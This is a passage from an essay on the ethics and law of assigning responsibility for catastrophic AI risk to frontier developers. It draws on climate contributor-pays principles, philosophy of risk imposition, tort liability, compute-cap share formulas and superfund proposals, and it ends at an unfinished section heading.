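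Experts in AI risk also assign developers much more responsibility than users for addressing AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can change their answers after seeing the others' answers and reasons. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The survey covered 24 risks, and for each risk they knew about, the experts scored seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible for addressing it) to 5 (primarily responsible).

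Developers of general-purpose AI and the group comprising governments, regulators and standards bodies both received median scores of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. Members of the public affected by AI mostly scored 2 or 3. Companies that provide computing power or data also scored comparatively low, though the survey combined the two types, and some experts objected that they differ.

These scores are consistent with the contributor-pays principle, but they don't show that the experts hold it. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation (how far an actor should take the lead), capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and causal influence (how far it causes or contributes to the harm), and asked for one score covering all three. An expert could give developers a 5 because they caused the problem or because they are rich and skilled, and the data would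 not distinguish the two. The high scores for governments suggest that capability and obligation counted for a good deal, since governments train few frontier models. The definition did not include benefit. The survey also treated general-purpose developers as one group, so its results can't be used to divide a burden between, say, OpenAI and DeepSeek.

Developers acknowledge less than the experts' judgments of their responsibility would suggest. For *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgements of the same 24 risks. Companies in the roles that experts had judged most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it. Among general-purpose developers, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues goals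 its makers did not intend. The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was listed when the researchers drew it in December 2025. Acknowledging a risk is different from causing it, but governments that used companies' own reports to measure contributions would probably learn most about the risks that are least embarrassing to admit.

### Contributors that change hands

The objection that many past emitters are dead has little force here, but companies do change hands. SpaceX acquired xAI, and the combined business still trains models. It should take on whatever xAI owed. Otherwise, any developer could escape responsibility for the risk it created by selling itself to a company that hadn't created any.

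People also move between companies, and several of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI. If contributions followed people, part of GPT-3 would be attributed to Anthropic. But OpenAI kept the model, the income and the lead, so it makes more sense to attribute GPT-3 to OpenAI. A version of the objection still applies to academic research. Some of the scientists who developed the basic methods of neural networks have died, and most of the others never owned a data centre, so they have no share of compute to reduce, however much they contributed.

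### "Someone else would have done it"

A developer can concede all of this and still argue that it made no difference, because a competitor would otherwise have trained much the same model a few months later. Anthropic uses part of this argument to explain why it builds AI despite worrying about it. In the constitution it published for its Claude models, Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

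Philosophers have long discussed harms that would have happened anyway. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither person made a difference to whether he died, yet it would be absurd to conclude that nobody killed him. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Courts have reached similar results. In 1920 Minnesota's highest court upheld a verdict against a railway whose fire had merged with another before reaching a man's property, even though the other fire might have destroyed the property on its own.

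So replaceability does not cancel a contribution, but it does make contributions harder to measure. Suppose developer A alone would create a 6% risk of catastrophe, B alone would create a 4% risk, and together they create 8%. Without A the risk would fall by 4 points, and without B by 2. If we hold each developer responsible only for the difference it made, we assign 6 points of the risk and leave the other 2 unassigned. With ten developers who could all replace one another, we would leave almost all of the risk unassigned.

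The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way round this in 1953. His method considers every order in which the parties could arrive, one at a time, and credits each with the average amount it adds. A adds 6 points if it arrives first and 4 if it arrives second, so its part is 5. B adds 4 or 2, so its part is 3, and the total is the full 8. The method also works when a danger appears only once two companies' discoveries are combined. Removing either company would remove the danger, so simple counting would count it twice, while Shapley's method gives half to each. However, the method requires estimates of how much risk there would be without particular companies, and nobody knows how much there would be if OpenAI had never existed.

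Anthropic also argues that its presence makes the outcome better. Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to a more enthusiastic chemist. Williams thought it mattered that George would be acting against his deepest convictions, but readers have disagreed about whether he should take the job. If George takes the job and makes a weapon, he has contributed to that weapon, even if keeping the other chemist out is a good justification.

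Anthropic may also be doing more than filling a place that another company would have taken. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that the company was buying compute aggressively. Competitors have to respond to a company growing that fast. The premise that powerful AI is coming anyway also depends on what the other leading developers do. If each goes ahead because it expects the others to, their shared belief in the premise helps make it true.

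### Credit for safety research

If Anthropic's presence makes AI safer, perhaps that should count in its favour. Companies that emit carbon dioxide often pay for an equal amount to be removed elsewhere, and a developer could likewise ask for credit for its safety research. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so removing a tonne can roughly cancel emitting one, though claimed removals often aren't real. AI risk has no such unit, so nobody can say how many published papers on detecting deception in models would cancel one larger training run.

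Some research both reduces AI risk and adds to it. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train AI systems from people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. They presented this partly as a way to make AI follow human wishes. OpenAI later used the technique to turn a language model that only continued text into ChatGPT, which sped up the AI race more than any other product. Safety research also uses compute, so a developer that doubled its safety work would appear to contribute more risk under any measure that counts all compute alike. Governments could subtract safety research from the total, but companies would then have a strong incentive to label ordinary product development as safety research.

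A workable rule might distinguish a developer's efforts to make its own models safer from help it gives to everyone. Testing its own model before release reduces the risk the developer creates, and a good measure of contribution would already reflect that. If it publishes a safety method that competitors adopt, it reduces risks that other companies created, so it has a better claim to separate credit. The developer should have to show that competitors adopted the method. The credit would reduce what the developer owes, but not what it contributed to the risk. Similarly, if Maya had mopped the floor before the water reached the neighbours, she would owe less, but she would still have flooded the kitchen.

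## Whether creating a risk is enough to owe something

The greenhouse gases in Neumayer's accounts have already warmed the planet. A compute cap, however, would come before the catastrophe it is meant to prevent, so a leading developer could accept every figure about its contribution and still reply that the danger has not yet hurt anyone. Whether this reply works depends on what people owe for risk imposition, or exposing others to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs.

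### Dynamite next door

Suppose Viktor keeps dynamite in his garage, a few metres from Lena's bedroom. Over a year, it has a 1% chance of exploding and destroying her $400,000 house, probably with her inside. The dynamite doesn't explode, he sells it at the end of the year, and Lena never finds out about it. Most people would say Viktor did something wrong, but it is harder to say what he did to Lena, whose year went exactly as it would have without the dynamite.

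Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that the risk itself made Lena worse off, because people want not to be in danger and their lives go worse when someone frustrates that desire. But Lena presumably objects to dynamite next door only because she doesn't want it to blow her up, and it didn't. The view also has trouble with risks that materialise. If another neighbour had faced half of Lena's risk and an explosion had then flattened both their houses, they would have lost the same thing, yet if risk is a harm, Lena would seem to have suffered more. Finkelstein replies that the harm of the explosion absorbs the harm of the risk, but it is unclear why a harm Lena had already suffered should disappear when something worse happens to her. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends a version of the view that risk is a harm and admits that it is widely unpopular.

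Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, argues instead that the damage is to Lena's autonomy. Someone who hides a trap on a path takes away other people's option of walking there safely, even if nobody ever tries. In the same way, Viktor took away Lena's option of sleeping safely in her own bed. Oberdiek accepts that some risks are too remote to have this effect, such as a trap in a distant forest that a city-dweller will never visit. The account fits AI risk awkwardly, because a model trained in California doesn't close off any particular choice for a shopkeeper in Lagos, although it may put her whole future in slight danger. It also has trouble explaining why Viktor should keep dynamite away from a newborn baby, who has no choices to lose yet.

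The contributor-pays argument doesn't need either theory, because people can wrong someone without harming her. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe describes a drunk driver, Beth, who narrowly misses a pedestrian, Adam, without his noticing. On several plausible accounts, Beth wrongs Adam, and whether she also harms him is a separate question. Lena can likewise complain that Viktor risked her life for his own convenience without asking her.

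If every risk wronged somebody, though, it would be wrong even to drive to work. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two solutions. One counts a risk as a violation of rights only above some threshold, and the other permits people to infringe rights but requires compensation. The paper finds serious practical difficulties with both, and concludes that the problem seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can explain where the threshold lies.

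For frontier AI, the exact threshold may not matter much. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about as many as the world's roads cause in nearly seventy years. A developer that produced a hundredth of that risk would account for 800,000 expected deaths, and any threshold that permits this would permit almost anything. But someone who thinks the chance is a million times smaller would calculate 80 expected deaths in total, and could reasonably compare the risk of training a frontier model to that of running a bus company. Developers can therefore appeal to the problem of paralysis only if the danger is very small.

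*Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes a different limit, under which it is wrong to risk a harm greater than people could realistically repair. Viktor could at least rebuild a house, but nobody could repair human extinction, so it would be wrong under this principle to risk extinction even at quite low odds. Taken literally, the principle may rule out too much, since many kinds of biological research carry a tiny chance of an irreparable disaster.

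### Paying for precautions

Viktor could owe Lena two things. If the dynamite explodes, he owes her compensation for what she lost. While it is still in the garage, someone should pay, say, $3,000 for blast-proof storage, and there is a good case that it should be him.

Courts usually refuse compensation when nobody has suffered harm. Adar and Perry (2022), in *Negligence Without Harm*, describe the case of Michael Buckley, a pipe fitter whose railway employer negligently exposed him to asbestos for three years. He had no symptoms, but he sued for his fear of cancer and the cost of medical check-ups. In 1997 the US Supreme Court rejected both claims. Adar and Perry think the law should let people sue over any foreseeable and unreasonable risk. Negligence law already imposes a duty to take care, so they find it odd that someone who breaches the duty is liable only if the breach happens to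 cause harm. The remedies they consider include court orders to stop the risky conduct and damages based on the size of the risk. Scheuerman (2012) opposes liability for mere exposure to risk, arguing that risk is not harm.

Damages based on risk would make Viktor pay Lena $4,000, or 1% of the value of her house, even though the house is still standing. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta defend David McCarthy's suggestion that existing compensation practices rest on a basic norm of holding people liable for the risks they impose. But this theory is disputed, and applying it to AI would require putting a price on the chance of extinction.

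Making Viktor pay for precautions is much easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on harm occurring. A blast-proof store is meant to prevent an explosion, so it makes no sense to wait for one before deciding who pays. If Viktor won't pay, Lena must buy the store herself or go on living in danger. Buying it would leave her $3,000 poorer, even if the dynamite would never have exploded. Shue's principle concerned people who take a benefit and leave others with the costs, as Viktor would be doing.

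None of these writers applies the point to compute, but it extends there easily. A compute cap is a precaution that imposes costs from its first day, such as higher prices for the hospital in Nairobi. If the danger makes the cap necessary, those who created the danger also created the costs of the cap, even if a leading developer is right that the danger has hurt nobody. The hospital can then ask why it should bear those costs.

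Buckley's case is the best legal evidence against this argument, because his check-ups were a precaution and the Court refused to make the railway pay for them. But the Court was deciding what an individual worker could sue for, and it worried about allowing unlimited claims. Governments often make people who create a danger pay for precautions. Quarry companies pay to store their explosives safely, and nuclear operators pay for containment buildings whether or not a reactor ever leaks.

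The debt for precautions also has limits that a debt for harm would lack. Viktor owes at most what the store costs, however many lives the dynamite threatens. He owes only for sensible precautions, so Lena can't demand a million-dollar bunker to guard against a box of fireworks. And once he has safely disposed of the dynamite, there is nothing left to guard against. An AI developer's old models may also have become harmless. The developer would then owe nothing for them unless they left a danger behind, such as through methods that others still use or a race that others are still running.

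A developer that paid for precautions or accepted a smaller share of a cap would still owe compensation to victims if the precautions failed. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that work on governing AI has concentrated on prevention and neglected who would compensate people harmed in other countries.

### What developers knew, and when

Viktor would have a better defence if a previous owner had hidden the dynamite under the garage floor, but only until he found it. Excusable ignorance is therefore a better defence against claims about the past than against bearing the cost of precautions from now on.

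*TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of AI risks, traces warnings about AI to the computer scientist Alan Turing in 1951 and the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960. In 1966 I. J. Good, another mathematician, added that machines might rapidly improve themselves until people lost control. It would be harsh to hold these warnings against a programmer in the 1990s whose best program could barely recognise handwriting, because people can't learn from a warning about a distant technology that their own work is dangerous.

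The people who founded the leading developers knew much more. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his biggest worry for this century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Later that year he said, perhaps half joking, that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but there would be great companies in the meantime. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was lead author of a 2016 paper on technical problems in AI safety.

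In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Later that year Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at between 10% and 25%, and in 2025 he put the chance of things going really badly at 25%. These estimates were for AI as a whole, so we can't infer from them how much of the danger he attributed to Anthropic.

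The statements from 2026 are also about existing models. In January, Anthropic described AI in its constitution for Claude as potentially one of the most dangerous technologies in human history. In April, as Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, it announced that one of its newest models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A developer that says this about its own product can hardly claim not to know what its next one might do.

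The excuse covers the Google researchers who published the transformer in 2017, since they were working on translation. It is much weaker for GPT-3 in 2020, because one of OpenAI's founders had described the danger before the company existed, though few people then expected a language model to cause it. It barely applies after the extinction statement of May 2023. If a developer's compute quadrupled every year, about 3% of the compute it had used by the end of 2025 came before that statement. Governments that measured contribution by compute could therefore ignore everything earlier and get almost the same result.

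Meta's leaders did not sign, and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time, publicly dismissed the fear of extinction. If governments judged each company by its own admissions, Meta would do better than Anthropic because it had been less worried or less candid. It would be fairer to judge companies by what a careful developer would have known. Meta had heard the same warnings as everyone else, including from its main competitors. Chinese developers had heard them at home. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a group of leading scientists, met in Beijing and called for decisive action to avoid catastrophe.

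### The sceptics' defence

A developer might answer that the warnings were only opinions, and that equally serious people disagreed. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied to the extinction statement on the day it appeared. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, they argued that the greatest risks of technology have historically come from the people who control it. An essay in the magazine Noema called extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, partly because such a system would face many physical limits. Nielsen (2025) thinks doubts about rogue AI have misled people into dismissing the whole danger. In his view, the basic problem is the power that superintelligence would give anyone who had it, because it would make other dangerous technologies easier to create.

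Some of the disagreement comes from people estimating different things. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave an average chance of 21.5% that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 without further safeguards. A group of forecasters cited in the same study put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century at about 3%. But the experts' definition of catastrophe included $100 billion in financial losses, which is less than the damage done by Hurricane Katrina, so a person can consistently accept both estimates.

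Even the lower figure doesn't excuse a developer. Viktor can't defend himself by saying that half the experts thought his dynamite was too damp to explode. Unless he had good reason to be sure it was, he was still risking Lena's life. A developer has a defence only if it reasonably believed that the risk was tiny, and executives who have publicly given odds of one in ten or worse can't claim that defence by citing sceptics. Disagreement about the risk still affects how much a developer owes, because it affects which precautions are sensible. A 3% chance of extinction would justify a costly cap, whereas a 0.0003% chance might justify only better monitoring.

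### Lawful, encouraged and in a race

Training a frontier model is legal almost everywhere, but a developer can still be liable for harm the model causes. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that American courts typically treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to show reasonable care. It adds that developers' own warnings make misuse of their models easier to foresee, which makes it harder for developers to avoid liability.

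The defence is even weaker for a company that helped keep the law permissive. California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic AI risk in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Anthropic had opposed an earlier draft, asking the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused instead of enforcing rules before any harm. After lawmakers amended the bill, Anthropic judged that it would probably do more good than harm, while OpenAI and Meta continued to object.

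States may not be able to use the defence at all. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges them to regulate AI. It argues that the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious and irreversible harm, has become a general principle of international law. Human rights law also requires states to protect life, and read together with the precautionary principle, this duty would cover threats whose probability is unknown. That would include extinction from AI, since the paper concedes that scientists have not agreed on its probability.

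Many governments would dispute the first step, since lawyers still disagree about what the precautionary principle requires. If Druzin and colleagues are right, the United States and China have been breaching an obligation to regulate, and they would have the most regulating to do because the leading developers are within their borders. But every state has this obligation, and it doesn't follow that a state that breached it should receive less compute.

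Developers can also point out that governments wanted them to build frontier AI. In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked its predecessor's order on AI safety in the name of American leadership. If a government urges a company to build something and then punishes it for doing so, the company has a fair complaint against that government, but not against a country like Kenya, which never urged it to build anything. Official encouragement is better seen as the state's own contribution to the risk, and whoever sets the cap could count it when deciding that country's share.

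The last excuse is that rivals were racing, so no company could reasonably be expected to slow down alone. This differs from replaceability, the claim that holding back would have changed nothing, because a developer could admit that it made a difference and still plead that it had no real choice. But people usually accept such a plea only from someone who faced a serious threat. A company that slows down loses customers and perhaps its lead, as companies often do when they behave well. A state that fears a rival's AI weapons has a better case. The race is also part of the danger, and a developer who cites it helped to create it. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave competition between developers or states the same average severity as dangerous capabilities, 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5, and a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

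### Paying without fault

Some areas of law rule out most of these excuses because liability doesn't depend on fault. Under strict liability, anyone who runs an abnormally dangerous activity pays for the harm it does, however careful they were. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues that developing frontier AI belongs in the same category. The rule covers only foreseeable harms, so someone who could not have known of a danger would not be liable. But it would be no defence that the activity was lawful or that competitors were doing the same thing.

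The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would make this rule law. It covers general-purpose models that are trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Their developers would be strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, did $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Victims would not have to prove that the model was defective. Developers that released a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions. Users, universities and cloud companies would be exempt.

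Like contributor-pays reasoning, the bill would charge those who create the risk, but its compute threshold is high. DeepSeek-R1 probably used only about a twenty-fifth of that compute. The bill also classifies frontier development as ultra-hazardous only when a model causes catastrophic harm. Developers owe nothing under the bill until then, so it doesn't directly support giving them smaller shares of a cap that prevents the catastrophe.

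Weil also points out that nobody can sue after extinction, and that a company that killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the harm. He would therefore have courts add punitive damages when an AI does some smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, so that the developer pays for the larger risk as well as the actual damage. Weil admits that this works only if there are many near misses. If a company can pay at most $10 billion and there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the damages could reflect a catastrophe costing up to $10 trillion. With only ten near misses, the limit would be $100 billion. His proposal comes close to charging for risk itself, but it applies only after somebody is hurt. It also doesn't cover developers who add to the danger indirectly. Weil suggests that Meta may have pushed its competitors to rush by releasing Llama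 3.1, but nobody could sue Meta for what a competitor's model then did.

Courts are unlikely to adopt strict liability for AI on their own, since Van der Merwe and colleagues report that judges are generally reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. Ramakrishnan, who also worked on that article, thinks negligence is a better basis because it takes more account of the benefits that risky activities bring to other people. Suppose a model is worth $100 million to society, of which its developer earns $20 million, and it causes an expected $30 million of harm. A strictly liable developer would lose $10 million by releasing the model and so would withhold it, even though releasing it would bring society a net gain of $70 million. Weil replies that liability slows innovation only when the expected harm starts to rival the benefits, but in this example it would deter release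 once the expected harm exceeded $20 million, a fifth of the benefits.

Ramakrishnan also objects that the threat of liability gives developers a reason not to investigate dangers or disclose what they find. Counting a company's own tests against it creates the same problem. Ramakrishnan wants governments or credible independent experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate properly. Under a cap, those inspectors would need to be in place before anyone announced that past contributions would affect shares, or developers might never collect the evidence.

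## Whether a smaller share is the right way to pay

A leading developer could accept that it helped to create the danger, agree to pay part of the cap's cost, and still ask to keep all its compute. Viktor would pay for Lena's blast-proof store with money, and nobody would expect him to hand a quarter of his dynamite to the other people on the street instead. Climate ethics offers a reason for making contributors accept smaller shares instead of paying money, but that reason depends on their having used up a limited budget, while the complaint against AI developers is mostly about danger.

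### The budget argument and the harm argument

Under the harm argument, past emitters owe something because their gases flood other people's homes and ruin their crops. Under the budget argument, the reason is that they used more than their share of the limited amount of gas the atmosphere can safely absorb. Blomfield (2016), in *Historical Use of the Climate Sink*, explains the budget argument with an image from the philosopher Axel Gosseries, in which everyone throws emissions into the same bin. Nobody suffers until the bin is full, and then people have to ask who filled it.

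The arguments call for different remedies because different people are owed. A family in Bangladesh whose house has flooded needs money or a sea wall, and a bigger emission quota for Bangladesh would do little for it. A country that wants to industrialise when the carbon budget is nearly used up has lost room to emit, and earlier emitters can make up for this by leaving it the room that remains. Smaller shares follow directly from the budget argument, but not from the harm argument. People often mix the two. *Quantifying national responsibility for climate breakdown* (Hickel, 2020) subtracts each country's fair share of a safe carbon budget from what it emitted between 1850 and 2015, and uses the excess to measure its responsibility for climate damage.

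The budget argument would suit AI well if it applied, because it doesn't depend on harm. Blomfield points out that it is hard to blame early emitters for climate harm, since the same emissions would have hurt nobody if the world had switched to clean energy in time. AI developers can likewise say that no catastrophe has happened. But if they had used more than their share of a fixed stock, they would owe the difference even without a catastrophe.

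But training a model doesn't use up a fixed stock of compute. When OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in 2020, the chips it had used could start another job the next morning. Chips do wear out, but factories make more. A cap limits how much compute the world has at any one time, so past training doesn't reduce the amount there is to divide. Only the chips a developer still runs count against the cap, and how to treat those is a question about the baseline.

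The safety margin that a cap provides may be running out, though. As algorithms improve, governments have to tighten the cap to keep the same capability out of reach, so companies whose research produced those improvements have used up some of everyone's margin. This is probably the best way to apply the budget argument to AI, but it requires measuring contributions to better algorithms rather than compute used. A university group that published a new training method may have used more of the margin than a company that spent 100,000 chips on a failed model. Giving up compute wouldn't restore the margin either, because nobody can unpublish the method. Money could compensate others for having to live with a tighter cap.

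Blomfield doubts the budget argument even for carbon, because it requires a fair share of the atmosphere in, say, 1900, when no process existed that could have settled one. Similarly, there was no compute cap in 2025, so nobody exceeded a quota that year. Caney argues more generally in *Just Emissions* that justice is concerned with people's whole package of goods, so it is unclear why any single good should have its own fair division. Nobody wants emissions for their own sake, and a country with plenty of geothermal energy can do without many of them. Nobody wants compute for its own sake either, and Kenya might reasonably prefer cheap access to AI services and a power station to a quota of chips it can't run.

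These objections don't excuse the leading developers. Blomfield is discussing dead emitters who could not have known what they were doing, and thinks those who carried on knowingly are accountable on other grounds. Developers who had heard the warnings also carried on knowingly, but what they owe depends on the danger they created, not on how much compute they used.

### Subtracting past use

Nobody appears to have proposed dividing compute by subtracting past use, but Neumayer's rule for carbon shows what it would involve. Each year a country receives its per-person share of that year's permits, minus an instalment on its debt for past emissions. If populations stay the same and the gases never decay, the yearly amounts add up to a simple formula. Let p be a country's fraction of the world's population, e its past use, E everyone's past use and R the remaining budget. The country's debt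 is e − pE, and subtracting this from its per-person share of what remains gives:

share = pR − (e − pE) = p(E + R) − e

Under this approach, each country gets an equal per-person share of the total, past and future combined, minus what it has already used.

Suppose the United States has used 75 units of compute, China 15 and everyone else 10, and that 100 units remain. These figures are illustrative, although the United States does have close to 75% of the world's AI chips. The three groups make up roughly 4.2%, 17.2% and 78.6% of the world's population. The American share is then 0.042 × 200 − 75, or −66.6. The table compares this with other ways of dividing the same 100 units.

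| Rule | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per person | 4.2 | 17.2 | 78.6 |
| Equal shares minus past use | −66.6 | 19.4 | 147.2 |
| Equal shares minus past use, with a floor of zero | 0 | 11.6 | 88.4 |
| Existing holdings | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| Holdings adjusted for contribution, λ = 0.5 | 66.7 | 19.8 | 13.5 |
| Holdings adjusted for contribution, λ = 1 | 46.3 | 31.5 | 22.2 |

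A negative share makes sense if countries can trade. The United States would have to buy 66.6 units from other countries to get back to zero, and then buy any units it wanted to use. Neumayer expects rich countries to pay for their past emissions in roughly this way, by buying permits from poorer ones. So even though this rule sets emission shares, it would work largely by moving money between countries.

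Without trade, an American share of −66.6 is impossible because no country can run fewer than zero chips. China and everyone else would together be entitled to 166.6 units when only 100 exist. Setting the American share to zero and scaling the others down gives China 11.6 units, less than the 17.2 it would get if history were ignored. Yet the rule is supposed to reward China for having used slightly less than its per-person share in the past. A floor of zero also removes the distinction between large and small contributors, since with these totals the United States would get nothing whether it had used 75 units or 9.

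Neumayer foresaw that a country's debt might exceed a whole year's permits, and proposed settling it over an agreed number of years. If the cap allowed 100 units a year, the United States would receive 4.2 of them. Putting them all towards its debt of 70.8 units would leave it with no compute of its own for almost seventeen years. This would take AI services away from American hospitals as well as compute from OpenAI.

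However, Neumayer's own method avoids this result for compute. He counts only the gas still in the air, so a country's debt shrinks as the gas decays. A finished computation leaves nothing comparable behind. If past use stops counting as soon as it ends, every country's debt is zero, and the rule gives equal shares per person.

Some climate philosophers have also moved away from giving rich countries smaller shares, though for a different reason. In *The Global Philosophy of the (Global) Carbon Budget*, Corvino and Andina note that limiting warming to 1.5°C would mean nearly halving carbon dioxide emissions by 2030 and reaching carbon neutrality by 2050. They argue that so little of the carbon budget is left to divide that rich countries' greater responsibility has to become a duty to help other countries with money and technology.

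### A milder reduction

Governments could instead start from existing holdings and reduce each party's share according to its contribution. If λ, the weight given to contribution, is one half, the American share falls from 75 to 75 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.75), or 46.9. China's falls from 15 to 13.9 and everyone else's from 10 to 9.5. These add up to 70.25, and rescaling them to 100 gives about 66.7, 19.8 and 13.5.

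This rule never produces a negative share, but China, the second-largest contributor, receives more than half of what the United States gives up. The baseline matters much more than the adjustment. Even with λ at 1, its maximum, the United States keeps eleven times what it would get under equal shares per person. If the rule started from equal shares per person, with λ at one half, the United States would get 2.8.

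A deeper difficulty is that contributor-pays reasoning provides no way to set λ. Under the budget argument the exchange rate is obvious, because each tonne that Britain emitted in 1900 used up room for a tonne that India might emit later. Under the harm argument, a developer owes part of the cost of precautions, which is in dollars, so someone would have to decide how many chips a dollar of inspections is worth. The chips would also go to whoever gets a share of the cap, and those may not be the people who faced the danger or paid for the precautions.

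Shue's version of the principle gives some support to smaller compute shares. Shue wanted extra burdens large enough to cancel an unfair advantage, and a developer's advantage may consist mainly of its lead in compute and the models that came from it. If AI comes to do most of the world's work, owning compute could become so valuable that a cash payment today would be trivial by comparison. But this argument would justify removing only the part of the lead that a developer gained by exposing others to danger, and nobody knows how large that part is.

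### Sending a bill

American states have recently tried charging polluters money. In 2024 the Vermont Legislature created a climate superfund, under which any company responsible for more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases would be strictly liable for damage in Vermont. Each company's bill would be proportional to its share of the covered emissions, and companies in the same corporate group would be liable for one another's bills. A similar clause for AI would make Google liable for Google DeepMind's bill.

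New York followed that December with a law to raise $75 billion over 25 years for projects such as flood protection and drains. According to *New York appeals climate Superfund rulings* (2026), the law covers companies' worldwide emissions from 2000 to 2024. A federal judge ruled against the law on 31 August 2026, finding that federal law overrode it and that charging foreign producers interfered in foreign affairs. A second federal court blocked it in September on similar grounds, and New York is appealing.

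Vermont's law may not survive either. Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York's Climate Superfund Act* reports that a court heard two challenges to Vermont's law in March 2026 but had not yet ruled. In late September, Winters (2026) wrote in *States want to make Big Oil pay for climate harm* that a case then about to reach the US Supreme Court could decide whether such efforts survive nationwide.

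The New York rulings were about whether a single state may charge companies for worldwide emissions. They did not reject charging contributors in proportion, so a group of governments running a compute cap would face different legal questions. As one would expect from laws based on harm, the laws also charge oil companies without requiring them to produce less, because New York regulates emissions separately.

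In *Building an AI Superfund*, Frazier (2024) proposes a similar scheme for AI, modeled on Vermont's. If AI led to a wave of cyberattacks, the developers of the models involved would pay part of the public cost of recovery. Companies that adopted AI quickly and caused unemployment would help pay for retraining. Frazier thinks dividing the costs may be easier than people expect, since a few developers dominate the market, but admits it is a big assumption that a meaningful fraction of attacks could be traced to AI.

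A fund for precautions would avoid most of the tracing, because it would cover the known costs of the cap. Suppose inspections and independent safety research cost $10 billion a year (an invented figure), and five leading American developers paid in proportion to the compute they used in late 2025. OpenAI's 28% would come to $2.8 billion. The estimate of its compute could easily be wrong by a quarter in either direction, but if a better estimate appeared, the fund could refund any overpayment with interest. If an error instead left OpenAI with too few chips for a year and a competitor overtook it, nobody could reverse the loss. Contributions to AI risk are hard to measure, so the ability to correct errors is a strong reason to prefer money to smaller shares.

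It is fair to worry that a rich company might treat even a large bill as a fee for carrying on. But the bill is only for past contributions, and the cap is there to prevent dangerous conduct in future. Governments could also withhold compute from a developer that refused to pay. The smaller share would then be a way to collect the debt, and would end when the developer paid.

### Covering one another's catastrophes

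Charging developers for precautions doesn't compensate victims if the precautions fail, and one company could hardly pay for a major catastrophe. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Friedman proposes that when a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. US insurers already have a similar arrangement for customers of an insurer that goes bankrupt.

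Each developer's share of the unpaid damages would depend on how much risk it posed. Regulators would estimate this from factors such as its compute, the size of its models and its AI revenue. Suppose one company caused $500 billion of damage and could pay only $200 billion. If three other developers had risk scores in the ratio 5:3:2, they would cover the remaining $300 billion by paying $150 billion, $90 billion and $60 billion. This would give them a reason to watch the company beforehand and share safety methods with it. Ordinary liability can't make a developer pay for pushing a competitor to rush, but this scheme could make it pay for part of the resulting damage.

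A company might take more risks if it expected others to cover its losses. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the company spend everything it has before anyone else pays. But he worries that this could destroy a company close to an important safety discovery, or let a less careful competitor buy what was left of it. His alternatives include treating the others' payments as loans that the company must repay.

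The scheme is an incomplete form of contributor-pays because it charges developers according to how risky they are when the catastrophe happens, so a company that started the race and has since become cautious might owe very little. It also collects nothing until a court finds someone liable. The scheme could supplement a fund for precautions, but the hospital in Nairobi would still bear the burden of the cap in the meantime.

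### Compute for safety work

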